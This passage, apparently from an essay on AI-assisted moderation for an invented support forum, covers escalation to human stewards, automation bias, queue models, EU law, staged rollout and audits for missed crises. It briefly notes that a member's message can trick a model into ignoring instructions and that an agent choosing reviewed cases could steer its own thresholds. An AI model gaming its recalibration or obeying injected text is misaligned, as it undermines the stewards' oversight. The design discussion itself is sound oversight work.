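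The number of investigations has grown quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the FBI was investigating more than 350 people tied to 764 networks, and Cross Timbers Gazette's *FBI Dallas warns of violent online networks targeting children* (2026) put the number at more than 450 that spring. Part of the rise may reflect greater police attention, and neither figure measures how many people the networks have harmed.

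### When a steward is the coercer

Suppose Neil is a steward. The silent handover would then deliver Leah's report to him, along with the saved evidence and her chosen channel. Freed and colleagues use the term *UI-bound adversary* for an abuser who has a legitimate user's access and works through a system's ordinary user interface. They had partners' phones and accounts in mind, but the term also fits an abusive steward who opens the case queue.

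One remedy is to exclude any steward who appears in the thread or has declared a relationship with the member, but this fails if Neil uses a different nickname as a steward or if nobody knows that he and Leah are a couple. Sending each case to two stewards prevents Neil from burying it alone, but it also makes him more likely to see it, which may be the greater danger for Leah. If he is one of ten stewards and the software picks at random, his chance of seeing the case is 10% with one steward per case and 20% with two.

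The invented forum therefore sends coercion alerts to someone outside the community, such as a trained contact at a partner organisation, who decides which steward, if any, should be involved. Members can also, without giving a reason, name stewards who must never see their reports. A member could misuse this to avoid a strict steward, but the only effect would be that someone else reads the case.

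These cases have to stay out of the ordinary queue altogether, because Neil would see from a locked entry or a missing case number that there was something to look for. Whoever runs the server can still read everything on it, so the saved evidence should be kept on a system that the outside contact controls. Sending cases to the outside contact also protects members from a founder when all the other stewards owe their positions to that founder. The drawback is that an outsider knows less about the community and may mistake a private joke for a threat.

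### Ordinary quarrels and the cost of silence

A category this broad could include ordinary quarrels, because people in arguments often tell each other what to do. Suppose 50 of the 200 daily cases are quarrels, and one quarrel a week involves coercion. Sending every quarrel to people would use about half of the 98 daily judgements left after the crisis alerts, and only one in 350 would involve coercion. If the list of signs reduced the alerts to three a day and still caught that case, one alert in 21 would involve coercion.

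These numbers are invented. A stricter list would miss more victims, and a false alert does little harm if the people involved don't see the response. Two friends who bicker about a borrowed phone would lose a little privacy, but they would never learn that someone had reviewed their argument.

The more serious objection is that silence leaves the victim alone. Leah may have mentioned her phone hoping somebody would ask about it. If nobody does, she may conclude that nobody cares, and Neil may conclude that he can carry on.

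The forum can offer some help without singling her out. Every page links to advice on partner abuse and blackmail, including a warning to think about safety and evidence before blocking someone or resetting a phone. These links also help counter bad advice from other members. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance in 4 of 30 relevant Reddit threads.

The agent may never respond visibly, but a steward sometimes may. If Leah openly asks the forum for help, Neil can already see her request, and a steward who has taken advice may decide that a careful public answer is better than none. The steward can weigh what Leah wants against what Neil might do, and can be held accountable for the decision.

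If Leah chose "no contact" when she joined and never writes again, the stewards can keep the evidence and seek advice, but she won't know that they have noticed. The forum therefore tells all new members that a person reads every report about coercion, though it may get no visible answer.

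## The handover to stewards and the quality of human review

A forum that promises its members a human reader must also get each case to that reader in time. Suppose a member called Viktor posts Tom's home address at nine in the evening, during the quarrel over Ines's question. The handover on the invented forum has six steps.

1. The agent stops. It cancels any message it was about to send to Viktor or Tom and, apart from the holding action, does nothing more in the thread.
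2. The holding action starts. The agent hides the address and tells Viktor that a steward will review his message.
3. The software builds a case file.
4. The software alerts the stewards on duty, and one of them, Amira, accepts the case.
5. Amira decides. She deletes the address, suspends Viktor for a week and warns Tom that people may have seen where he lives.
6. Amira returns the thread to the agent but keeps control of anything that involves Viktor.

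The agent stops after the handover so that members don't get two answers. If Tom got an automated reminder about his tone just after Amira's warning, he would reasonably wonder whether anyone was in charge. The separate crisis detector keeps monitoring the thread.

Until Amira accepts, the case belongs to nobody. Her acceptance takes it off the other stewards' lists, so that two of them don't both write to Tom or each assume the other has. If she then does nothing for thirty minutes, perhaps because she lost her connection, the case goes back to the others. Some cases also need a particular steward. Bachar and colleagues suggest research into escalating cases to reviewers with different levels of expertise, and the invented forum sends crisis alerts first to stewards who have had some training.

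When Amira returns the thread to the agent, she can attach an instruction. In the case of the two old friends the agent scolded, she would tell it to leave their jokes alone. Without that instruction, the agent would probably escalate the same misunderstanding a week later.

### The case file

Amira should be able to decide without searching the forum. Her file contains these items, in this order:

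- the messages in their original words, with the part of the thread around them
- the rule, limit or category that caused the handover
- the holding action and the time it ends
- the agent's earlier interventions against these members, marked as unreviewed
- earlier decisions by stewards about the same members
- anything relevant that the software could not find out, such as whether Viktor and Tom know each other
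- the agent's score and suggested decision, which stay closed until Amira has noted her own view

The messages come before any summary because a summary can leave out the line that changes their meaning. A language model can still save Amira time by pointing to the rule that might apply. Kath and colleagues describe tools that do this, and cite a proposal that a model should supply reasons to help human experts in hard cases. They also suggest that, after the decision, a model could check the moderator's explanation for vague or unprofessional wording before the moderator sends it.

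The agent's verdict comes last because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The least experienced rated about 80% of the scans correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right answer and about 20% when it suggested a wrong one. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The study didn't test stewards reviewing quarrels, but Amira would also see a confident suggestion beside ambiguous evidence.

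Asking people for their own answer before they see an AI's advice seems to help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this along with other designs that made people think before accepting the advice. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. Stewards who find the extra step annoying may type anything to get past it.

Amira sees the verdict after noting her own view, and may then change her mind. Hiding it altogether would waste information, since an accurate score can help a steward notice an attack she would have dismissed. Crisis alerts don't require the note, because she should be writing to the member instead.

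### What congestion does to waiting times

A team that can judge 120 cases a day has too little spare time to handle 115 promptly. The standard single-queue model, M/M/1, assumes that cases arrive at random moments, that review times vary randomly around an average (12 minutes here), and that reviewing continues day and night. If *λ* cases arrive each day and the stewards can judge *μ*, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days, which is 4.8 hours for this team.

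At 100 cases a day, that is 1/20 of a day, or 72 minutes. At 115 it is 1/5 of a day, or 4.8 hours, so 15% more cases make the wait four times as long. Some cases take much longer than these averages. If stewards take cases in order of arrival, one in twenty takes more than 3.6 hours at 100 a day and more than 14 hours at 115.

At 120 cases a day, the mean wait never stabilises. Stewards sometimes have nothing to do and can't recover that time later, so the queue keeps growing. The invented forum would have this problem, because its budget of 22 crisis alerts and 98 other cases uses all 120 judgements. To keep the mean wait near 72 minutes, the stewards can plan for only 100 cases, which leaves the agent with about 120 ordinary cases a day instead of 100.

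Facebook found the same pattern when it modelled its own reviewers. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that replays past cases and reviewers' schedules to test changes before the company makes them. One proposed change was to move a queue of cases to reviewers in Texas. In the simulation, this raised the share of time those reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. Their spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, out of 1,660. The simple formula predicts that such a drop would make the wait about eight times as long, and in the simulation it became about seven times as long.

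*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, proves that if the load grows by a constant percentage while review capacity grows by a constant amount, adding capacity only delays the overload. If the forum's 100 daily handovers grow by 3% a month, they will pass the team's capacity of 120 after about six months. Hiring enough stewards to double that capacity delays the overload by about two years, and doubling it again adds only another two. Halving the growth rate doubles the time until the load passes any given capacity. The paper proposes attaching a cost to each submission. That would be wrong for cries for help, but a forum can slow the growth by fixing whatever makes its detectors raise needless alerts.

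### Escalating according to the queue

A review is a greater burden when stewards are busy, but the two escalation lines don't show how much greater. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that accounts for the review queue.

In their model, software can see what type of post has arrived, but only a reviewer can tell how harmful that particular post is. For each type, the software works out the expected loss per hour from keeping a post up and from removing it, and takes the smaller one, *r*. It multiplies this by the time *ℓ* for which people would see the post. The result is the expected loss if nobody reviews it. The software sends the post to a reviewer when

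*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, used to estimate how much one more post would delay the others. The weight *β* sets how much a post's expected loss counts against that delay.

Without a review, hiding the comment "Still pretending to be ill, then?" had the lower expected loss, at 7. With a weight of 1, the agent asks a steward if no more than seven similar messages are waiting, and otherwise hides the comment itself. For a comment with a 0.95 chance of being an attack, the expected loss without a review is 0.5, so the agent asks only if no similar message is waiting. Stewards would see almost everything on a quiet evening and only the most doubtful cases on a busy one. On the invented forum, the rule could apply only within the bands, because a hard threshold doesn't move when stewards are busy.

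Lykouris and Weng judge each rule by its *regret*, the average loss beyond that of an idealised plan with the same number of reviewers. If software decides everything, regret can grow in proportion to how long posts stay visible. The same can happen if people review everything, because the queue grows until posts have run their course before anyone reviews them. Fixed thresholds can do as badly as software alone if every post falls outside them. Under the new rule, regret grows at most with the square root of how long posts stay visible. If they stayed visible 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on regret would rise about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed rule of a broad class can avoid square-root growth, so their rule is close to the best possible.

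They then ran a simulation of 500,000 time steps in which the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two. The new rule's regret stayed close to zero. Five policies that didn't account for the queue did much worse, including one that was given the expected numbers of posts and reviewers. But the simulated software was also given information about how harmful each type of post tended to be, which a real forum has to learn from its stewards' decisions.

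Software that learns from stewards' decisions can fail to learn, because stewards decide only the cases it sends them. Lykouris and Weng constructed an example in which half of the texts and 95% of the videos were harmful. A version of the rule that learned as it went always had reviewers work on the longer queue, which held the texts. It almost certainly never had a video reviewed, so it had no evidence against videos and left them all up. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by adding a queue that reviewers handle first, which holds one post at a time of a type the software has too little data on.

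### A separate queue for rare, urgent cases

Crisis alerts are the forum's equivalent of those videos. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, reviewers work on the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they handle each type, even when the harm of each type is known. A single message from someone who may be suicidal would therefore wait behind a queue of seven quarrels.

Suppose the forum instead gives its 22 daily crisis alerts their own queue, and stewards interrupt other work when one arrives. In the same single-reviewer model, the waits become:

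| Cases a day, including 22 crisis alerts | Mean time for every case in one shared queue | Crisis alerts, if they go first | Other cases, if crisis alerts go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 minutes | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 15 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 115 | 4.8 hours | 15 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| 119 | 24 hours | 15 minutes | 29 hours |

At 100 cases a day, other members wait 16 minutes longer so that people in danger wait almost an hour less. An increase in quarrels also doesn't affect the crisis queue. The 15 minutes include a 12-minute review, but a conversation with someone in danger may take an hour, so a real forum would need more than one steward who can respond.

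The separate queue also keeps software that has become good at ordinary cases from deciding urgent ones. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models that sort patients' messages by urgency. Its results did not support letting any of them work alone. The paper suggests that future systems might accept a label automatically, under audit, when models agree that a patient needs only self-care, while keeping human review for urgent and emergency messages even when all the models agree.

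Stewards can review the ordinary queue by priority instead of age. Facebook's simulator can rank cases by their "review value", which depends on the severity of the content, how many people will probably see it and how long a review takes. By that measure, an insult in a thread that forty people are following ranks above the same insult in an abandoned thread.

### Nights and absent stewards

The single-queue model assumes somebody is always reviewing. Suppose the stewards work only from eight in the morning until midnight but still judge 120 cases a day. If 100 cases arrive evenly around the clock, 33 are waiting at eight, and the stewards don't clear the backlog until six in the evening. The mean wait is three hours even if nothing else goes wrong. At 115 cases a day, the backlog lasts until after ten at night.

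Most quarrels can wait until morning, when many will have ended and a steward can close them quickly. Serious cases need a plan for when no steward answers, and that plan depends on whether it would be worse for the agent to intervene wrongly or to fail to intervene.

| Case | Holding action | If no steward answers |
|---|---|---|
| A post shows someone's home address | The agent hides it | It stays hidden until a steward decides |
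| A member carries an attack into other threads | The agent pauses that member's posting | The pause ends after an hour, and the case stays open |
| A member may be suicidal | None, except hiding details of a method | A fixed helpline message goes out after ten minutes, and the alert goes to an outside partner |
| An adult asks children which school they attend | None that the adult could notice | The alert goes to an outside child protection contact |
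| A member may be under coercion | None | The outside contact already has the case |

The agent gains no powers when its alerts go unanswered. If it could extend a pause or reply to a suicidal member because no one had responded, it would act most freely when nobody was watching. The people running a real forum might be tempted to allow this, since the agent is always available.

Outside backup could come from a paid crisis service, a charity, or the stewards of a similar forum in another time zone. These people would know less about the members than the forum's own stewards do, so their authority can be narrow. They could talk to a member in danger, call emergency services or extend a pause until morning, but they couldn't remove anybody. Members should know that the backup may read their messages.

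Before anyone needs help, the software should also check whether a steward is on duty. On the invented forum, each night's steward confirms by eleven. If nobody has confirmed, crisis alerts go straight to the partner, and the forum shows a notice that no steward is available until eight, with helpline numbers. Everyone sees the notice, so it doesn't single anyone out. If a forum can't find a partner, it should not describe itself as monitored at night.

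### Tired people and rare cases

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees the truth about a post. Earlier calculations showed that the escalation lines move a long way if stewards err in even 10% of cases. Escalated cases are more ambiguous than the rest, so a steward who is right about 90% of ordinary messages may be wrong more often on them. The paper on patients' messages makes this point about its own results, which assumed that clinicians would classify every escalated message correctly.

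People also make more mistakes when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading is different from searching an image, but a steward who has opened twelve false crisis alerts in a row may well read the thirteenth less carefully.

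The workload is also heavier than it sounds. At 12 minutes each, 120 cases a day take 24 hours of work, so ten volunteers would each have to give nearly two and a half hours every day of the year.

Some review work can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said that reviewing disturbing material had damaged their mental health. Volunteers on a support forum usually have no employer to provide counselling, and some joined because they have the same illnesses as the people they are reading about. On the invented forum, any steward can decline a case without giving a reason, no steward takes two crisis cases in a row, and images in the case file stay hidden until the steward chooses to see them.

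These protections reduce the team's capacity. If it fell from 120 judgements a day to 110, the mean wait at 100 cases a day would double to 2.4 hours. The forum should accept the longer wait for quarrels, because it will lose more capacity if its stewards burn out and leave.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that requiring human review does much good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people generally can't provide that oversight, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed algorithms seem safe and letting agencies shift blame to the officials who work with them. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the proposed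 oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Green's criticism applies to part of the hypothetical design. If Amira approved whatever the agent suggested, saying that "a steward decides" would protect only the agent's reputation. The criticism applies less to the bypass categories, where the agent suggests nothing and the steward has to talk to a person. Stewards also know things about their members that an official reading a stranger's file does not. But that advantage disappears when a tired volunteer opens her thirtieth case of the evening and has never heard of the two people involved. The forum therefore has to check that its stewards catch the agent's mistakes, rather than assume they do because they have the power to.

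### Whose judgement counts as correct

Measuring an error rate requires a correct answer, and people disagree about what that is. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three sets of decisions about the same ten comments from the news site AOL. There were two comments for each of five categories, which were violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and the exposure of private information. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied its AI system's initial decisions and its professional moderators' final ones. It also asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up.

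Users would have kept 66% of the comments. The AI system initially published seven of the ten, and the professionals approved five. Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%.

Both figures are low. Two people who kept 66% and 70% of comments at random would agree 56% of the time, so users and the AI system agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. The AI system and the professionals disagreed about four comments, including both examples of hate speech. In more than a third of the decisions to keep a comment, users accepted that it was toxic but thought it was not bad enough to remove.

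Barnoy warns that the AI system's agreement with users doesn't make it more accurate or legitimate. In 84% of decisions about comments that exposed private information, users would have kept the comment, and a forum that followed them might have left Tom's address online. The comparison between the AI system and the professionals is also uneven. The system could be lenient because it still sent the comments it published to a moderator, whose decision was final.

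Ten comments are too few to show how the three groups differ in general, and users saw them without the thread or the author's name. OpenWeb also designed and ran the survey, although Barnoy analysed the data independently. The study does show that replacing one kind of judge with another can change a community's standards even if nobody rewrites the rules. If a forum evaluates its agent against its stewards' decisions, it is measuring agreement with the stewards, who may be stricter than the members they serve.

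### Meta's move to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is running the largest test of replacing human reviewers. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers.

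Some of Meta's reasons are good. It wants machines to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people the kind of harm that led to the 2020 settlement. It also describes an account takeover that a human reviewer could easily have missed. Someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless alone, but the system detected the combination. Meta reports that in another early test, its systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

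The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 *Financial Times* report that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* reported expected savings of billions of dollars, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason. It said its models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more real violations.

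These two figures come from Meta's internal tests, as heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) notes. Meta's public statements don't give the number of cases, the languages, the underlying error rates or who decided what counted as an error. A limited search found no independent check. If, hypothetically, people were wrong in 10% of cases, 13% fewer errors would mean the models were wrong in 8.7%.

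Employees gave a different account. In June, one told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rapid change had too little oversight. Critics inside the company also thought its performance measures were inadequate, a criticism Meta rejected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November other employees described to *The Guardian* "skeleton teams", some half their former size, and systems that misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could fix a mistake. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional, repeated the two figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

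The employees were anonymous, and some may have feared for their jobs, so their accounts can't show how common the mistakes were. The accounts also don't contradict Meta's figures. A system could make fewer errors on average and still make more in smaller languages, or make errors that are harder to correct because the people who used to correct them have left.

The models also learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions. If Meta reviews fewer cases by hand, the models will have fewer new decisions to learn from, and Meta may not notice when slang or tactics change. Lykouris and Weng's videos are an extreme case of this problem.

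The comparison with "humans" is also wrong for a support forum, because Facebook's reviewers may spend only a few seconds on a case about strangers. A model that outperforms them might still do worse than a steward who remembers that Ruth lost a job after hiding her illness.

### Whether the more accurate judge should decide

Suppose nonetheless that a careful, independent test found the agent more accurate than the stewards. Insisting on a human decision as a matter of principle would then mean more wrongly hidden jokes, more missed attacks and longer waits. The extra errors would harm people, who would take little comfort from knowing that a person had made the decision.

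That argument is sound if the errors have roughly equal weight, but it fails if a few cases matter far more than the others. For example, in an invented test of 10,000 cases, ten are grave. An ordinary error has a weight of 10, and a missed grave case has a weight of 1,000.

| | Stewards | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all | 1,000 | 870 |
| Grave cases missed | 1 | 10 |
| Total cost | 10,990 | 18,600 |

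The agent makes 13% fewer errors but does 69% more harm. An agent that also made 870 errors but missed no grave case would do only 8,700 units of harm, and the comparison would favour it. The average error rate is the same for both agents, so a forum has to test the grave cases separately, and collecting enough of them may take a long time.

A person who loses an account or gets a visit from the police can also expect somebody to answer for it. That requires someone who can explain the decision, reverse it and face consequences if it was a bad one. A human doesn't have to make every decision, since a company or a team of stewards can take responsibility for what its software does. Meta keeps people involved in appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, apparently for similar reasons.

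An appeal to the same model is worth little, because the model would probably repeat its first score. Appeals need a person who did not make the original decision and has time to review it. If members appeal against one in twenty of the agent's 120 daily decisions, the stewards receive six more cases a day, and the mean wait rises from 72 minutes to about 103. If the stewards can't take on those six cases, the forum has given its agent too much to do. The next section covers the appeal rights that some laws provide.

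On the invented forum, an agent that proved more accurate than the stewards could therefore decide more of the minor, reversible cases, as long as members could appeal to a person. In serious cases, it could add a human reviewer but never remove one. If Amira dismissed a crisis alert that the agent still scored highly, a second steward would read the message. If she took a message seriously, her decision would stand even if the agent scored it low.

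## Who sets the thresholds, and how they are tested and changed

After a week of false alarms about printers, Amira, a steward, wants to raise the score at which a crisis alert reaches the stewards. She could do it in a minute on the settings page, but the members who might need that alert wouldn't know, and the other stewards might find out only when an alert failed to arrive. The invented forum therefore decides in advance who may change which settings.

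| Who decides | What they decide | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers and courts | Duties to report abuse, protect personal data and, for larger services, hear complaints | New laws and rulings |
| The platform, meaning whoever runs the servers | What the agent's account can do, and that crisis alerts stay on | The operator decides and tells members |
| The community | The bands, the score lines and whether to have an agent at all | Stewards propose, members get two weeks' notice and then vote |
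| The agent | Nothing about its own limits | It doesn't |

Each level can restrict the agent further, but cannot give it a power that a higher level has withheld. Members could vote to switch off mediation, for example, but not to let the agent remove people. They also can't vote away the bypass categories, because a majority may care little about a danger that affects only a few people. In Barnoy's survey, for instance, most of the AOL commenters would have left private information online.

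An agent could also move its own limits indirectly. If the forum recalibrates its scores each month on the cases that stewards reviewed, and the agent chose those cases, its past choices would shape its future thresholds. Stewards therefore add randomly chosen cases to each recalibration. Ordinary software holds the limits, and the agent's account can't open the settings.

### What administrators asked for

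In *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers where they would draw such lines. The volunteers ran or moderated servers on Mastodon and five similar systems, where each server sets its own rules and exchanges posts with others. In two-hour sessions, they responded to sketches of AI tools and to two imagined scenarios. In one, an AI removed a long-standing member's post after several minor violations.

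Participants generally wanted a "co-pilot" that advises people. Many of them set conditions like these:

- Administrators answer for whatever the AI does.
- The AI takes no action that a person can't reverse.
- It starts with no power to act and gains some only after a good record.
- Each community sets its own thresholds and can switch the AI off.
- The AI leaves a note of its reasons.
- Members hear about it beforehand. Some participants wanted only an announcement, and others wanted a vote, individual consent or time to move to another server.

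Some participants wanted software to act on its own in more cases than the word "co-pilot" suggests. One administrator wanted it to delete suspected child sexual abuse material immediately, even if it was sometimes wrong, because reports had waited ten hours. Another agreed that software should act, but only in ways that could be undone. A third would let it delete accounts that showed several signs of spam together, and a fourth supported automatic action against clear threats and racial slurs. But many participants thought posts about mental health needed human judgement, and one pointed out that the author might simply be venting.

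The administrator who favoured immediate deletion also noted that US moderators must preserve and report abuse material. Hiding the material as a holding action would remove it from view immediately and preserve it for reporting.

The study did not interview ordinary members, and participants were mostly reacting to tools they had never used. Nine of the 20 came from LGBTQ+ servers, whose members have particular reasons to distrust automated moderation. Mastodon users who dislike their server's AI can also move to another server. To avoid the agent, a member of a support forum would have to leave the people who know about her illness, which is a reason to give her more say before the agent starts.

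### Why a prompt is not a constitution

Some of the administrators wanted to upload their guidelines and have the AI follow them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach, called *policy-as-prompt*, does not reproduce community governance.

Their technical argument is that a forum's rules are only some of the instructions the model receives, and the model's developer can add others that take priority. Suppose the forum allows members to describe past overdoses, but the developer has told the model to avoid the subject. The agent might hide posts that the forum permits, and the stewards might not be able to read the developer's instruction. A member's message can also contain text that tricks the model into ignoring its instructions.

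Volunteer moderators work out what a rule means by discussing hard cases, and the rule changes as the community does. If an agent applies the rule, they get less practice interpreting it. They may start wording rules to suit the model, or they may keep the prompt secret for fear of evasion, so members can't read the instructions that govern them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, and that people should be able to contest the outcome.

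This is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much skill moderators would lose. The UFO server, with its tolerated conflict channel, also illustrates that written rules were a poor guide to moderation before language models. The objection is strongest against a forum that stops discussing cases. On the invented forum, stewards still decide about 100 cases a day. They discuss one disputed case together each week, and if the discussion changes their view of a rule, they rewrite the public rule before changing the prompt.

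### Complaints and automated decisions in European law

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain about moderation decisions. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must give reasons for its decision on a complaint and promptly reverse mistakes. Qualified staff must supervise complaint decisions, which platforms may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". A program may therefore remove a post without human involvement, but staff must be involved in deciding any complaint about the removal.

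The Act applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, according to a European Parliament summary. But Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises (broadly, those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover) from these complaint rules. A growing company keeps the exemption for 12 months after it passes the limit, unless its platform is very large, as Prighter also explains. Article 20 therefore doesn't bind the invented forum, which has volunteers and no revenue.

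Other duties in the Act have no such exemption. If the forum counts as a hosting service, it must describe its automated moderation in its terms and give members reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts. The silent handover in Leah's case restricts nobody, so these duties would not require the forum to notify Neil.

Small size gives no exemption from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The ban covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has warned that suspending an account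 or removing content can count as such a decision. The Board adopted the final version of its guidelines on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*.

The GDPR probably applies to the invented forum if it is based in the EU or serves people there. The exemption for purely personal or household activities is unlikely to cover a forum with about 1,400 members. Article 22 restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, and most of what the agent does alone is probably too minor to qualify. A reminder about tone doesn't significantly affect anyone, and only a steward can remove a member. An hour's pause is less certain, because it could matter a great deal to someone who has nobody else to talk to. The rules are also stricter for automated decisions based on health data, which is common in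 a support forum. Such decisions normally require explicit consent or a specific basis in law.

A steward's signature may not be enough to make a decision count as human. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. If Amira always followed the agent's score, a court might treat that score as an automated decision too.

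Article 22 may change. AK Europa reports that the European Commission wants to move away from the article's general ban. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, dropped the proposed changes to the article's structure. The Council's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that negotiations were still under way in late May.

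### Releasing a change in stages

Suppose the stewards want the agent to start sending private reminders about personal remarks. They introduce the change in four stages, in an order that Civic AI also recommends.

The first is *shadow running*, in which the agent reads every message for four weeks and records what it would do, but sends nothing. Stewards then compare its record with their own decisions. The forum receives about 560,000 messages over those four weeks, including 5,600 that need a response. Crisis alerts are an exception. If the software detects a suicidal message, it alerts a steward immediately, because nobody should leave such a message in a log to avoid affecting the test.

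Shadow running can't show how Ruth would react to a reminder, since she never gets one. In the second stage, the agent therefore works in a randomly chosen tenth of the threads. The forum picks threads instead of members so that two people in the same quarrel get the same treatment. Volunteers may mind reminders less than other people, so the forum doesn't rely on them. Some administrators prefer individual consent, which this design doesn't require, so members can opt out, and the stewards count how many do.

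An agent that would send 120 reminders a day across the whole forum sends about 12 in this stage. Stewards review all of them after dealing with members' own cases.

*Automatic rollback* is the third stage and runs alongside the second. The software restores the previous settings when errors reach a fixed limit, without waiting for a meeting. Suppose stewards normally overturn 5% of reminders, and the limit is 12 overturned reminders in a batch of 100. Chance alone would then trigger a rollback in about one batch in 230. If the true overturn rate rose to 20%, about 99 batches in 100 would trigger one.

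The agent needs more than eight days to send 100 reminders, so waiting for that many is too slow to catch serious errors. A single generated reply to a crisis message therefore switches the agent off immediately. Rollback can't unsend a message, and it must never leave the forum without crisis detection. When the stewards replace the crisis detector, the old one keeps running beside the new one, and an alert from either reaches a steward.

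After four weeks and about 336 reminders without a rollback, the agent moves to general use. The checks continue because members, slang and models all change.

### The cases nobody escalated

A steward can count false alarms because each one arrives in the queue. Missed cases never reach it, so a detector that misses many of them can look excellent in the forum's records.

Stewards can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the messages that the software left alone, but a sample of 3,000 puts only a loose limit on the miss rate. Suppose they find no missed case. If the true miss rate were 0.1% of messages, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can rule out only rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.) On the invented forum, 0.1% is 20 messages a day, ten times the number of crisis signals.

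A detector that missed every crisis would probably pass this test. Only one message in 10,000 is a crisis signal, so a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the stewards would have to read about 30,000 messages, which would take 167 hours at 20 seconds each.

Stewards can find more missed crises by looking where misses are likely. The second crisis check drops about 180 alerts a day, of which about one in 950 is real. A sample of 3,000 dropped alerts would therefore contain about three missed crises, compared with about 0.04 in 3,000 random messages. Stewards can also read messages that drew replies such as "Are you OK?" and the last posts of members who suddenly stopped writing. These targeted samples don't show the overall miss rate, and they omit messages that neither the software nor any member noticed.

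Written test cases help to fill that gap. Suppose the stewards write 300 crisis messages and the detector catches them all. By the same shortcut, it could still miss up to 1% of similar messages, or about seven of the 730 real signals a year. This estimate holds only if real messages resemble the test messages, and people in despair may not write as stewards imagine. The set therefore includes slang, dialects, indirect messages such as Tom's, and requests for help on someone else's behalf. It also includes harmless jokes, because otherwise a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

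Results need to be counted separately for each group, because an average over all languages could hide a failure in one of them. According to leaked documents cited by York and McSherry, Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. A third of the test cases are also withheld from the people who adjust the detector, so they can't tune it to pass those cases.

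Once a month, at an unannounced hour, a steward posts a test message in a hidden thread and measures how long a colleague takes to open the alert, because tests of the detector don't cover whether anyone responds.

### Retesting after a model change

A forum's agent can pass all of these tests and then change overnight because a company has updated the model. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, June 2026) examined how much such changes matter. The study used about 71,000 pairs of a forum post and a reply that challenged it, from nine communities on Reddit and the discussion site Moltbook. Models had to respond as the post's author or decline to respond.

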